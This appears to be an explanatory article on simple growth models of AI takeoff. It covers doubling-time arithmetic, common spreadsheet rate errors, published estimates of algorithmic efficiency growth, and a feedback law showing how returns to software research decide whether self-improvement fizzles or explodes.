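# Simple growth models of AI takeoff: what they can bound and how their assumptions drive the result

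## What a takeoff model calculates

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from speeding up research somewhat to far exceeding the best humans. To estimate how long it could last, forecasters often build toy models, which use a few equations and parameters to show how assumptions lead to results. Many fit in a spreadsheet. The modeller picks a measure of AI progress and a rule for how fast that measure grows once AI does part of the research, then runs the rule forward until the measure reaches a chosen level.

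### Good's argument and the missing speed

The reasoning behind the growth rule dates back to the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), describes the same process as a chain in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one.

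Good's argument does not determine the speed of takeoff, because it doesn't specify how much better each machine is than its designer or how long each one takes to build. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 1, the second improves on it by 0.5, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before, so that ability runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but ability never reaches 2. If each machine is instead 50% better than its designer, the tenth successor is about 58 times as able as the first machine. Those ten generations would take ten months if each took a month to build, or thirty years if each took three years.

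In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the open problem as how much further improvement a machine gets from reinvesting its improved thinking. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which went critical in Chicago in 1942. Its growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because uranium releases a small share of its neutrons after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

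Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute Good's "unquestionably". In their models, an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if research is held back by an input that AI cannot supply. Good also thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century, in a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*. That date was a separate guess that no step of his argument supports, and it proved wrong.

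### The quantities that grow

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems contributing to the development of better AI systems. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term whether AI does almost none of the work, all of it, or any share in between, and whether the gains fizzle out or explode. Other authors reserve it for full automation. In Ord's broader sense, recursive self-improvement was already under way by 2026, but the term does not imply any particular pace.

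Most toy models track software efficiency, or how much AI capability or work a given amount of computation yields. To measure it, researchers fix a level of performance and compare how much computation systems needed to reach it in different years. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match it by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

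A doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double, and one formula recovers it from any two measurements:

doubling time = elapsed time ÷ log₂(growth factor)

A 700-fold increase over seven years is about 9.5 doublings, or one roughly every nine months. Efficiency that triples every year doubles every 7.6 months, and efficiency that grows tenfold a year doubles every 3.6 months.

Such figures leave out capability improvements, where a new system does something better than an old one or for the first time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) separates these from efficiency improvements, where a new system uses less computation to do roughly what an old one did. Capability improvements are much harder to quantify, and they may have mattered more.

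Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that algorithms for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, become three times as efficient each year. Together, these estimates imply that effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year, doubling every three months or slightly longer. Multiplying the two assumes that better algorithms and bigger computers are interchangeable. This is a convenient approximation, but there is some evidence that algorithmic gains are larger in the biggest training runs than in small ones.

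Modellers also disagree about where takeoff starts and ends, so "takeoff takes three years" means something different in each model. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, measured it from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The AI Futures Model, which Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues describe in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), gives odds for how long it will take to get from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI that is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

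### Kinds of growth

The table starts four quantities at 1 and lets each follow its own rule.

| Year | Linear: add 1 each year | Exponential: double each year | Faster than exponential: multiply by 2, then 3, then 4, then 5 | Faster than exponential: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 4 |
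| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | no finite value |

Linear growth adds a constant amount per year. Exponential growth multiplies by a constant factor per year, so its doubling time never changes. Growth is faster than exponential when the yearly factor keeps rising. The last two columns both show faster-than-exponential growth, but they end very differently.

The right-hand column follows a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells. Suppose AI systems do all the work of making computers faster. When computers double in speed, the AI systems do too, so the next doubling takes half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years, and the curve rises to infinity at the end of the fourth. At year 3 it has only just caught up with the linear column, so a few early data points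 don't reliably show which kind of growth is under way.

Economists most often model this with an equation in which the rate of improvement is proportional to current capability raised to some power. Under that equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a property of the equation, and that other equally simple equations produce growth like that in the fourth column, which is faster than any exponential but finite at every date. Which kind of growth a model produces depends largely on its returns to software research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

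Whether growth is called linear or exponential also depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating. But Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of an underlying playing strength, and measured by that strength, the same programs have improved exponentially. A claim that AI is improving exponentially therefore needs to specify which quantity is growing.

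### Two meanings of "intelligence explosion"

Some authors use "intelligence explosion" to mean acceleration that sustains itself. Forethought uses "software intelligence explosion" in this sense, for AI progress that keeps accelerating from better software alone while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. Others mean that capability goes to infinity in finite time, as in the table's last column. Cunningham and colleagues use this stricter meaning and call the weaker idea "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in human labour, training computation or other outside inputs.

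The fourth column of the table fits only one of the two meanings, because it accelerates without end but never becomes infinite. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers takes the moderate view that the core idea is Good's recursive mechanism, whether or not anything diverges to infinity. The definition in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a sceptical paper, requires accelerated growth in a specified quantity and a resulting discontinuity in human history, but it doesn't require anything to become infinite either.

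Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Modellers whose curves reach infinity usually assume that real progress will stop following the curve before then, because intelligence has some ceiling or because each round of improvement needs a minimum time. Such a curve can still be useful over a long range of capability. The infinity hardly matters for dating milestones, since any milestone worth dating is at a finite level of capability, which the curve reaches earlier.

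### The anatomy of a spreadsheet model

The simplest takeoff model is a spreadsheet with one row for each month. The top row holds a starting value, say a software efficiency of 1 in January 2027. Each later row applies a growth rule to the row above, such as adding 10%. The modeller chooses a threshold, say 10, and finds the first row that reaches it. Here the value is 9.8 in January 2029 and 10.8 in February, so the model's date is February 2029.

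A spreadsheet with a fixed time step can never reach infinity, however explosive its growth rule, because it takes finitely many steps before any date and each step adds a finite amount. In Solomonoff's example, a quantity grows each year at a rate equal to its own square divided by four, and the continuous curve becomes infinite in year 4. A sheet of yearly rows with the same rule gives 3.65 in year 4 and passes 100 only in year 7. Monthly rows track the curve more closely, but every value is still finite. Ord thinks the steps are partly real, since designing and training a new system takes time and the improvement feeds back only afterwards. A modeller should therefore choose the row length as carefully as the growth rule.

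Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a larger model with the same parts and eight parameters. The model starts in January 2026, with software efficiency growing fivefold a year and AI able to do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in AI research. Under the growth rule, research speeds up as that share rises, because people work only on the remaining tasks. Human labour is twice as productive when half the tasks are automated, and a hundred times as productive when 99% are. The threshold is 99% automation. Kwa ran the model many times with parameters drawn at random from ranges, and the median run crossed the threshold in 2032.

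The starting growth rate is the input best supported by data, though the published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5 times a year, for pretraining at small scale, to 10 times a year, for all the software that goes into a model. The share of research that AI already does is less well supported. Kwa took his parameter ranges from other models and from asking around, and calls them "basically educated guesses". The calculation that Cunningham and colleagues prefer requires knowing how much AI companies spend running AI systems for their own research, but they found almost no public data on this.

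Past progress gives some idea of how research effort turns into better software, but the model is mainly used for conditions that nobody has observed, and there the modeller has to choose the shape of the growth rule. Kwa made automation follow an S-shaped curve partly because that is the simplest choice for a quantity that must stay between 0 and 100%.

Modellers choose thresholds almost entirely by judgement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues, for example, extrapolate METR's time horizon, which is the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. They then guess which horizon would amount to fully automated coding. The resulting date is calculated from the modeller's inputs and adds no information to them.

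### Forecast, conditional statement or bound

A takeoff model by itself calculates only what follows if its assumptions hold. Treating the result as a forecast of what will happen also requires believing those assumptions. With the settings Davidson chose in 2023, his model gave 2040 as the date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks. Computation and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer figures the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The 2040 result was sound as a conditional statement, but anyone who had taken it as a forecast would have had to move the date about a decade earlier.

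A forecaster who starts from a conditional result has to adjust for what the model omits. With Lifland's own settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for fully automated coding. He moved his personal forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. The model also gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within three years. He raised that to 60%, largely because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy.

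An upper bound is the most a quantity can reach if the model's assumptions hold. If each cycle of improvement takes at least a month and at most doubles software efficiency, then efficiency can double at most twelve times in a year, a 4,096-fold increase. A forecast needs a good estimate of the typical cycle, but a bound only needs a duration no longer than the shortest possible cycle and a gain no smaller than the largest possible one. If any input errs toward slower growth, actual growth could exceed the bound.

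METR's model does not quite establish a latest plausible date for crossing the threshold. Its 2032 date is a median, so half of Kwa's simulated runs cross later. He deliberately chose several assumptions that slow progress, including that AI never automates quite all of the research, but he also says that one of his simplifications, the formula for combining labour with computation, pushes towards earlier dates.

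## The spreadsheet with a fixed doubling time

The simplest growth rule multiplies every row by the same factor. The spreadsheet described above does this with efficiency, which grows by 10% a month and so doubles every 7.3 months for as long as the sheet runs. Modellers usually describe such a sheet by its doubling time, because they can compare that number directly with measurements of past progress.

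### The formula

If software efficiency starts at E₀ and doubles every d months, its value after t months is

E(t) = E₀ × 2^(t/d)

With a doubling time of three months, each monthly row is 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, times the row above, so the column runs 1, 1.26, 1.59, 2. Solving the formula for time gives the number of months T that a G-fold gain takes:

T = d × log₂(G)

The logarithm is the number of doublings in the gain.

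| Gain | Doublings | Time if efficiency doubles every month | Every 3 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold | 10.0 | 10 months | 2.5 years | 6.6 years |
| Millionfold | 19.9 | 20 months | 5.0 years | 13.3 years |
| Trillionfold | 39.9 | 40 months | 10.0 years | 26.6 years |

Suppose one modeller thinks superintelligence needs software a million times as efficient as today's, and another thinks it needs a trillion times. The second threshold is a million times higher, but at the same doubling time it makes takeoff only twice as long. If they agree on a millionfold gain but the first expects a doubling every month and the second every eight months, takeoff lasts 20 months for the first and more than 13 years for the second. Takeoff time is proportional to the doubling time d but only logarithmic in the required gain G, so the projected date depends largely on the assumed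 doubling time. Raising the threshold tenfold always adds about 3.3 doublings, which take a little over three months at the fast rate and more than two years at the slow one.

Published growth rates come in several units. In its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, the research institute Epoch AI lists the growth in training computation for frontier language models in three equivalent forms: fivefold a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. A doubling time of d months multiplies the quantity by 2^(12/d) each year, so doubling every month is 4,096-fold growth a year, doubling every three months is 16-fold, and doubling every eight months is 2.8-fold.

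Yearly growth factors exaggerate the differences between fast rates. Doubling every month gives a yearly factor of 4,096, which is 256 times the factor of 16 from doubling every three months, but it reaches any threshold in a third of the time. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) avoids this problem by using doublings per year, because twice as many doublings per year halve the time to any threshold.

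### Rates that do not match the rows

A common spreadsheet error is to enter a continuous growth rate where a per-period rate belongs. Economists often quote continuous rates, which compound at every instant. A quantity that doubles each month has a continuous rate of ln 2, or 69.3% a month. A spreadsheet with monthly rows compounds only once a month, so the correct entry for monthly doubling is 100%.

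If the modeller enters 69.3%, each row is 1.693 times the one above. After 20 months the sheet shows about 37,000-fold growth, whereas doubling every month gives about a millionfold. The sheet's values double every 1.3 months and pass a million in month 27 instead of month 20. A continuous rate g per row is equivalent to entering growth of e^g − 1 per row.

Dividing a yearly percentage by twelve causes the opposite error and overstates growth. Tenfold growth in a year is an increase of 900%, and a twelfth of that is 75%. But a quantity that increases by 75% every month grows about 825-fold in a year. The correct monthly increase is 21.2%, because the twelfth root of 10 is about 1.212.

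Readers can easily make both mistakes because papers use different conventions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives continuous rates, with a central estimate for efficiency of 0.92 a year. At that rate, efficiency grows by a factor of e^0.92, or about 2.5, each year and doubles every nine months. A reader who took the figure for 92% annual growth would calculate a doubling time of 12.8 months and a ten-year gain of about 680-fold instead of 9,900-fold.

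Counting how many rows the finished column takes to double catches all of these errors. Once the factor is right, monthly and yearly sheets of a fixed-rate model agree exactly on every date they share. In models where the growth rate changes, such as Solomonoff's, the row length affects the results.

### What a constant rate assumes

A constant rate can look like the neutral choice, since it simply continues the trend. But it makes a specific assumption about research. Tadepalli uses a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

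growth rate of technology = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

Here R is the amount of research, A is the level of technology already reached, and δ is a constant. The exponent β is positive because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. For the growth rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast:

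λ × growth rate of research = β × growth rate of technology

A fixed doubling time therefore assumes that research input grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of new ideas.

Tadepalli estimates that staff at frontier AI companies, one measure of research input, grew about 2.4-fold a year after late 2022, close to his estimate for efficiency. Suppose that efficiency doubles whenever cumulative research doubles, and that research has been growing at that rate, so that both double about every ten months. If companies then stopped hiring and AI contributed nothing, the next three doublings would take 14, 28 and 56 months. A spreadsheet that kept the ten-month doubling time would greatly overestimate the speed of progress.

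Once AI does the research, the extra input can come from the AI systems themselves. In a toy model from Forethought, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. The same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes four papers and the third takes eight, the workforce and the number of papers required both double each time, so every doubling takes two months. This is the special case in which returns to software research equal 1.

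A constant rate is too slow if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last, because the growing AI workforce then finishes it sooner. It is too fast if each doubling needs more than twice as much, or if software is approaching its effective limits. Modelling either case requires a doubling time that changes. Forethought suggests that progress could still stay near the balance point between these cases, because people might hold AI research back when it seemed too fast and lift the restrictions when it seemed too slow, as many governments did with COVID lockdowns.

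The assumption of a fixed doubling time matters most in claims such as "efficiency doubles every month after automation". Forethought estimated in 2025 that efficiency was doubling about every six months, and made a ballpark guess of "a month or two" for the doubling time once AI had automated the research. In a fixed-rate spreadsheet, switching from six months to one raises the first year's gain from fourfold to 4,096-fold. The spreadsheet then shows a thousandfold gain within ten months of automation, but this only restates the monthly doubling time. By entering that figure, the modeller has assumed that a large AI workforce speeds up research sixfold and that the speed-up lasts as ideas get harder to find. Whether takeoff would be fast depends largely on those two assumptions, and the spreadsheet provides no evidence for either.

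### Measured doubling times

Many growth models start from a doubling time of about eight months for algorithmic efficiency. The figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation that uses a model's size, training data and publication date to predict how well it guesses the next word of a text. They estimated that the training computation needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

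Their equation assumes a constant rate of progress, so the result is not evidence that the rate was constant. When they allowed the rate to change once, at the start of a chosen year, they found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but they had too little data to rule out a milder one. Their trend implies a 22,000-fold gain when extended from 2014 to 2023, but they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

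*The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026), written by a co-author of the original estimate, uses updated data and widens the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year, or a doubling every 2 to 20 months. It also describes an objection from Parker Whitfill as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The equation treats every company's software as equally good at any given date, which Whitfill argued could bias the result in either direction. The true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

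In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured progress with an index that places results from 38 benchmarks on a single scale, instead of using word prediction. The training computation needed to reach a given level on the index fell about sixfold a year. To separate better software from bigger training runs, they needed to know how much models improve from computation alone, and they had enough data for only three families of models, all from Meta's Llama series. The estimated yearly gain from software was fourfold, fivefold or 20-fold, depending on the family. With statistical error, the range is from no improvement to 50-fold.

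A third kind of estimate tracks what users pay. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. Cheaper hardware and stronger competition explain part of that fall. To remove the effect of competition, the paper looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which therefore probably sell close to cost. It also divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a decline of about threefold a year.

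They based this figure only on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. But when they included all open-weight models, the adjusted price of a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, did not clearly fall.

The fastest estimates measure how quickly later developers catch up with an existing level of capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training computation needed to match a given capability falls 16- to 60-fold each year. A commenter objected that the result depends on a few models, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient algorithms with enormous amounts of computation, which would make the models that later matched them look like huge improvements in efficiency.

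Three of the estimates in the table below rest partly on judgement. MIRI's 20-fold figure is its author's overall guess after weighing the evidence. Epoch AI's tenfold figure is also its author's best guess. It covers all stages of training, including the later stages that refine a model, on which companies publish little data. Tadepalli's figure is an average in which he chose to give half the weight to the price estimate from Gundlach and colleagues and the rest to three estimates of training efficiency. One of those three, from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), implies a doubling only about every eight years, because it leaves out improvements that help mainly in large training runs.

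| Source | What it measures | Growth per year (interval) | Doubling time in months (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Training computation for a fixed word-prediction score | 2.7-fold (1.8–6.3) | 8.4 (4.5–14.3) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training computation for a fixed level on a benchmark index | 6-fold (1–50) | 4.6 (2.1 to no doubling) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of use for a fixed GPQA Diamond score, open-weight models, net of hardware | 3.2-fold (1.5–6.8) | 7.1 (4.4–19) |
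| MIRI | Training computation to match a level already reached, overall guess | 20-fold (2–200) | 2.8 (1.6–12) |
| Epoch AI | Training computation at all stages, best guess | 10-fold (2–50) | 3.6 (2.1–12) |
| Tadepalli | Weighted average of price and training estimates | 2.5-fold (1.5–7.5) | 9.0 (4.1–20) |

The intervals are not strictly comparable. Those from MIRI and Epoch AI are 80% ranges, the one from Gundlach and colleagues is a 90% range, and the other three are either 95% ranges or combinations of several 95% ranges.

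Some of these figures agree by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three of them: the eight-month figure from 2024, a guess of fourfold a year (6 months) by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the threefold figure (7½ months) from *The Price of Progress*. But the first concerns the cost of training a model and the third the cost of using one, and there is no general reason for the two to fall at the same speed.

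The right estimate depends on which quantity the spreadsheet models. The number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of hardware can run depends on how much computation each one uses while working, so the relevant measure is the cost of use, with the effects of hardware improvements and changing profit margins removed. Training efficiency is the relevant measure for the quality of the next model. Forethought chose its six-month figure as the midpoint between the eight-month training figure and a price-based figure of about four months, though it acknowledged that the price also reflected cheaper hardware and lower margins.

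The same number can also refer to different quantities. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives the same tenfold yearly rate as Epoch AI, but for effective compute, which includes roughly fourfold yearly growth in the computation used for the largest training runs. Dividing out that growth leaves 2.5-fold for software, or a doubling every nine months. A modeller who put the full tenfold rate into a spreadsheet with fixed hardware would be counting hardware growth that the model rules out. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) suspects that the tenfold yearly gains rumoured at AI companies have a subtler version of this problem, because the method probably used to estimate them gives a figure that depends partly on how much training runs grew over the same period.

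All this uncertainty carries over to the date. If Epoch AI's guess of a tenfold gain per year held constant, a millionfold gain would take six years. It would take three and a half years at one end of Epoch's 80% interval, 20 years at the other, and 15 years at Tadepalli's average.

Even the central guess, that efficiency grows tenfold a year, is hard to reconcile with what is known about particular models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a nearly millionfold difference in efficiency. The Epoch AI essay says their algorithms look too similar to easily explain such a difference. It suggests that much of the gain came from better training data, and some from algorithms whose benefit grows with the size of the training run.

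### From more efficient to more capable

When the efficiency column reaches a million, the software needs a millionth of the computation it once needed for the same work. The AI isn't necessarily a million times as capable, or able to do anything new, because that depends on whether its developer uses the freed computation to train a stronger system or to run more copies of the existing one.

For the first option, Ho and colleagues provide a rough conversion. On their benchmark index, capability rises by a constant amount each time training computation is multiplied by a given factor:

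capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

Better software raises b. Across the three Llama families, k averages 0.168. A millionfold efficiency gain used entirely for training is equivalent to a million times as much computation, which adds 0.168 × ln(1,000,000), or 2.3 points, to the index. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so the gain is about four times the gap between them. A fitted formula also links the index to METR's time horizon, and by that formula the same 2.3 points would let AI complete tasks about 5,000 times as long. Both multiples are far below a million, and both results extrapolate far beyond the data.

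Some efficiency gains don't raise the highest capability developers can reach. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation, but this gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the computation used to train the teacher. As Epoch AI explains, distillation reproduces existing capabilities with less computation but doesn't let the same computation reach higher ones. Estimates of catch-up progress can include many gains of this kind, so a modeller who uses these estimates to predict when the strongest future systems will arrive may get dates much too early.

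The second option, running more copies, requires an assumption about what a larger number of workers can do. Forethought builds this assumption into its definition of a software doubling, which includes any capability improvement that raises the AI's cognitive output as much as doubled efficiency would. This conveniently puts every kind of progress into one column and counts advances that pure efficiency measures miss. But it means that enough copies of a weak system are worth as much as one strong system.

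Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model therefore separates how much AI can produce on the tasks it can do from the share of research tasks it can do. He still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a single task, which he considers easier to accept than treating them that way across research as a whole.

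With the two separated, efficiency alone soon stops helping. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited efficiency can multiply total research by at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, a measure of how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. If AI can do half the tasks, Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 gives a ceiling of about six times the output of the human researchers alone. Nobody has measured σ directly, and the range he considers puts the ceiling anywhere from 2 to almost 60. Whatever its value, once research is close to the ceiling, the efficiency column can go from a million to a trillion with almost no effect on the amount of research.

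## Feedback: when the doubling time itself changes

Once AI systems do the research, progress changes the doubling time in two ways. Better software lets the same hardware run more AI researchers, which shortens the next doubling, but ideas also get harder to find, which lengthens it. In a feedback model, a single number, the returns to software research, determines which effect is stronger.

### Deriving the feedback law

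Let I be all the research anyone has done on AI software so far, and let S be software efficiency. Set both to 1 at the moment AI takes over the research. The returns to software research, r, connect the two:

S = I^r

Doubling I multiplies S by 2^r, so efficiency doubles r times. Now hold the hardware fixed and let AI supply all the research. Twice as much efficiency means twice as many AI researchers, so research accumulates at a rate proportional to S:

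dI/dt = c × S

The constant c sets the initial speed. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives the feedback law:

growth rate of S = r × c × S^(1 − 1/r)

If r is 2, the exponent is 0.5, and a hundredfold gain in efficiency multiplies the growth rate by ten. If r is 0.5, the exponent is −1, and every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate.

The law is easier to use in a spreadsheet when it is expressed in doublings. For S to double, I has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Meanwhile the workforce has doubled. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives

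length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

### Three regimes

Suppose the first doubling takes one month. The table shows what follows for three values of r, with all times in months.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the previous one | 0.89 | 1 | 1.19 |
| Length of the 5th doubling | 0.63 | 1 | 2 |
| Length of the 20th doubling | 0.11 | 1 | 27 |
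| Total time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | 4.0 | 5 | 7.3 |
| Total time for 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | 8.3 | 20 | 164 |
| Total time for 40 doublings (about a trillionfold) | 9.1 | 40 | 5,407 |

When r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and their total length is finite. At r = 1.2, they add up to at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.891), or 9.2 months. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the model reduces to the spreadsheet with a fixed doubling time. When r is below 1, the doublings get longer. Efficiency still grows without limit, but in the long run only as a power of time, t^(r/(1 − r)), which is t^4 at r = 0.8 and linear growth at r = 0.5.

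With a fixed doubling time, raising the threshold from a millionfold to a trillionfold gain doubles the length of takeoff. The same change adds less than a month at r = 1.2 and more than four centuries at r = 0.8. Yet the three curves start out close together. They reach a 32-fold gain after 4 months at r = 1.2, 5 months with a fixed doubling time and 7.3 months at r = 0.8, so an observer with noisy measurements could easily mistake one for another.

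Research has diminishing returns even when r = 1. Doubling the total research then doubles efficiency, so each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. If every new idea raised efficiency by the same percentage, each doubling would take the same amount of research, and no finite value of r would be high enough to describe this.

The law so far assumes that two researchers achieve as much in one month as one does in two. In the equation from the economics of innovation used for the fixed-rate spreadsheet, this means λ = 1. With a lower λ, which allows for duplicated work, each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. Since r = λ ÷ β, the threshold is still r = 1, but how far r is from 1 matters less. With λ = 0.5, twenty doublings take 12 months at r = 1.2 and 51 months at r = 0.8. *GATE* (2025), a larger model of AI automation, uses λ = 0.4 and r = 1.25.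 In the feedback law, those values make each doubling only about 5% shorter than the last.

### A workforce that writes papers

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's toy model for Forethought gives the same result without calculus. In the model, each AI researcher writes one paper a month, every AI can do every research task, every paper represents the same amount of progress, and better software makes AIs cheaper to run but never more productive.

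In Eth and Davidson's balanced case, every doubling takes two months. They also describe a "fizzle", in which each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, and an explosion, in which each needs 1.5 times as many.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
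| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.13 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.84 |

In the explosion, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, so the total time approaches eight months. The number of papers required grows by a factor of 2^(1/r) with each doubling, so r is 0.63 in the fizzle and 1.71 in the explosion.

To rebuild this table from S = I^r, a modeller also has to count the papers written before automation. For the first doubling to take two papers, the starting stock must be one paper in the fizzle (cumulative counts of 1, 3, 9, 27) and four in the explosion (4, 6, 9, 13.5).

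A fizzle can still be fast at first. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency grows about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r were 0.9 and the first doubling took only three days, the first year would contain about 30 doublings. Forethought roughly estimated that AI progress at the time, including hardware growth, was six doublings a year. The second year would bring only about a year and a half of progress at that rate. At r = 3, by contrast, if the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

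### Where the model stops applying

In Solomonoff's example, each doubling takes half as long as the last. The feedback law gives this result only as r goes to infinity. Solomonoff started from Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing performance, and in effect assumed that the same amount of research would always produce another doubling. Ord points out that Moore's law has taken more and more labour and capital to sustain.

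The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that such a model can reach infinity with much weaker improvements. Suppose that doubling computers' speed halves the time needed to design the next generation. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. If it is only n times as fast, they don't, because the total design time is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

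The nuclear reactor in Yudkowsky's example also has a threshold at 1, but just above it the neutron level doubles at regular intervals, whereas with r held just above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of one month, the 40th doubling takes about eight hours and the 100th takes 28 seconds. No one could design, train and test a better AI system in 28 seconds, so the equations must stop describing real research some time before month 9.2. They fail because, in them, research takes effect the instant it is done and any number of researchers can usefully work at once. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill similarly argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even infinitely many copies of a brilliant researcher couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, since they would have to wait for experiments to finish and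 some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

Ord compares this to physics, where an infinity in a model often means that some neglected effect must take over at that point. He thinks the most important neglected effect here is the generation time, which is how long one improvement takes to produce the next. He proves that a model built from separate cycles reaches infinity at a finite date only if the cycles shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time and the gains add up to more than any finite level. The table applies his result to several cases.

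| Length of each cycle | Gain in each cycle | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Fixed amount | Linear |
| Constant | Fixed percentage | Exponential |
| Constant | Rising percentage | Faster than exponential, but always finite |
| The nth cycle takes 1/n as long as the first | Any finite gain, however large | Always finite |
| Half as long as the last | Fixed amount | Infinite at a finite date |

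Doubling times can't replace generation times in this test. If every cycle takes a year but the gain per cycle grows fast enough, the doubling time falls towards zero while capability stays finite at every date.

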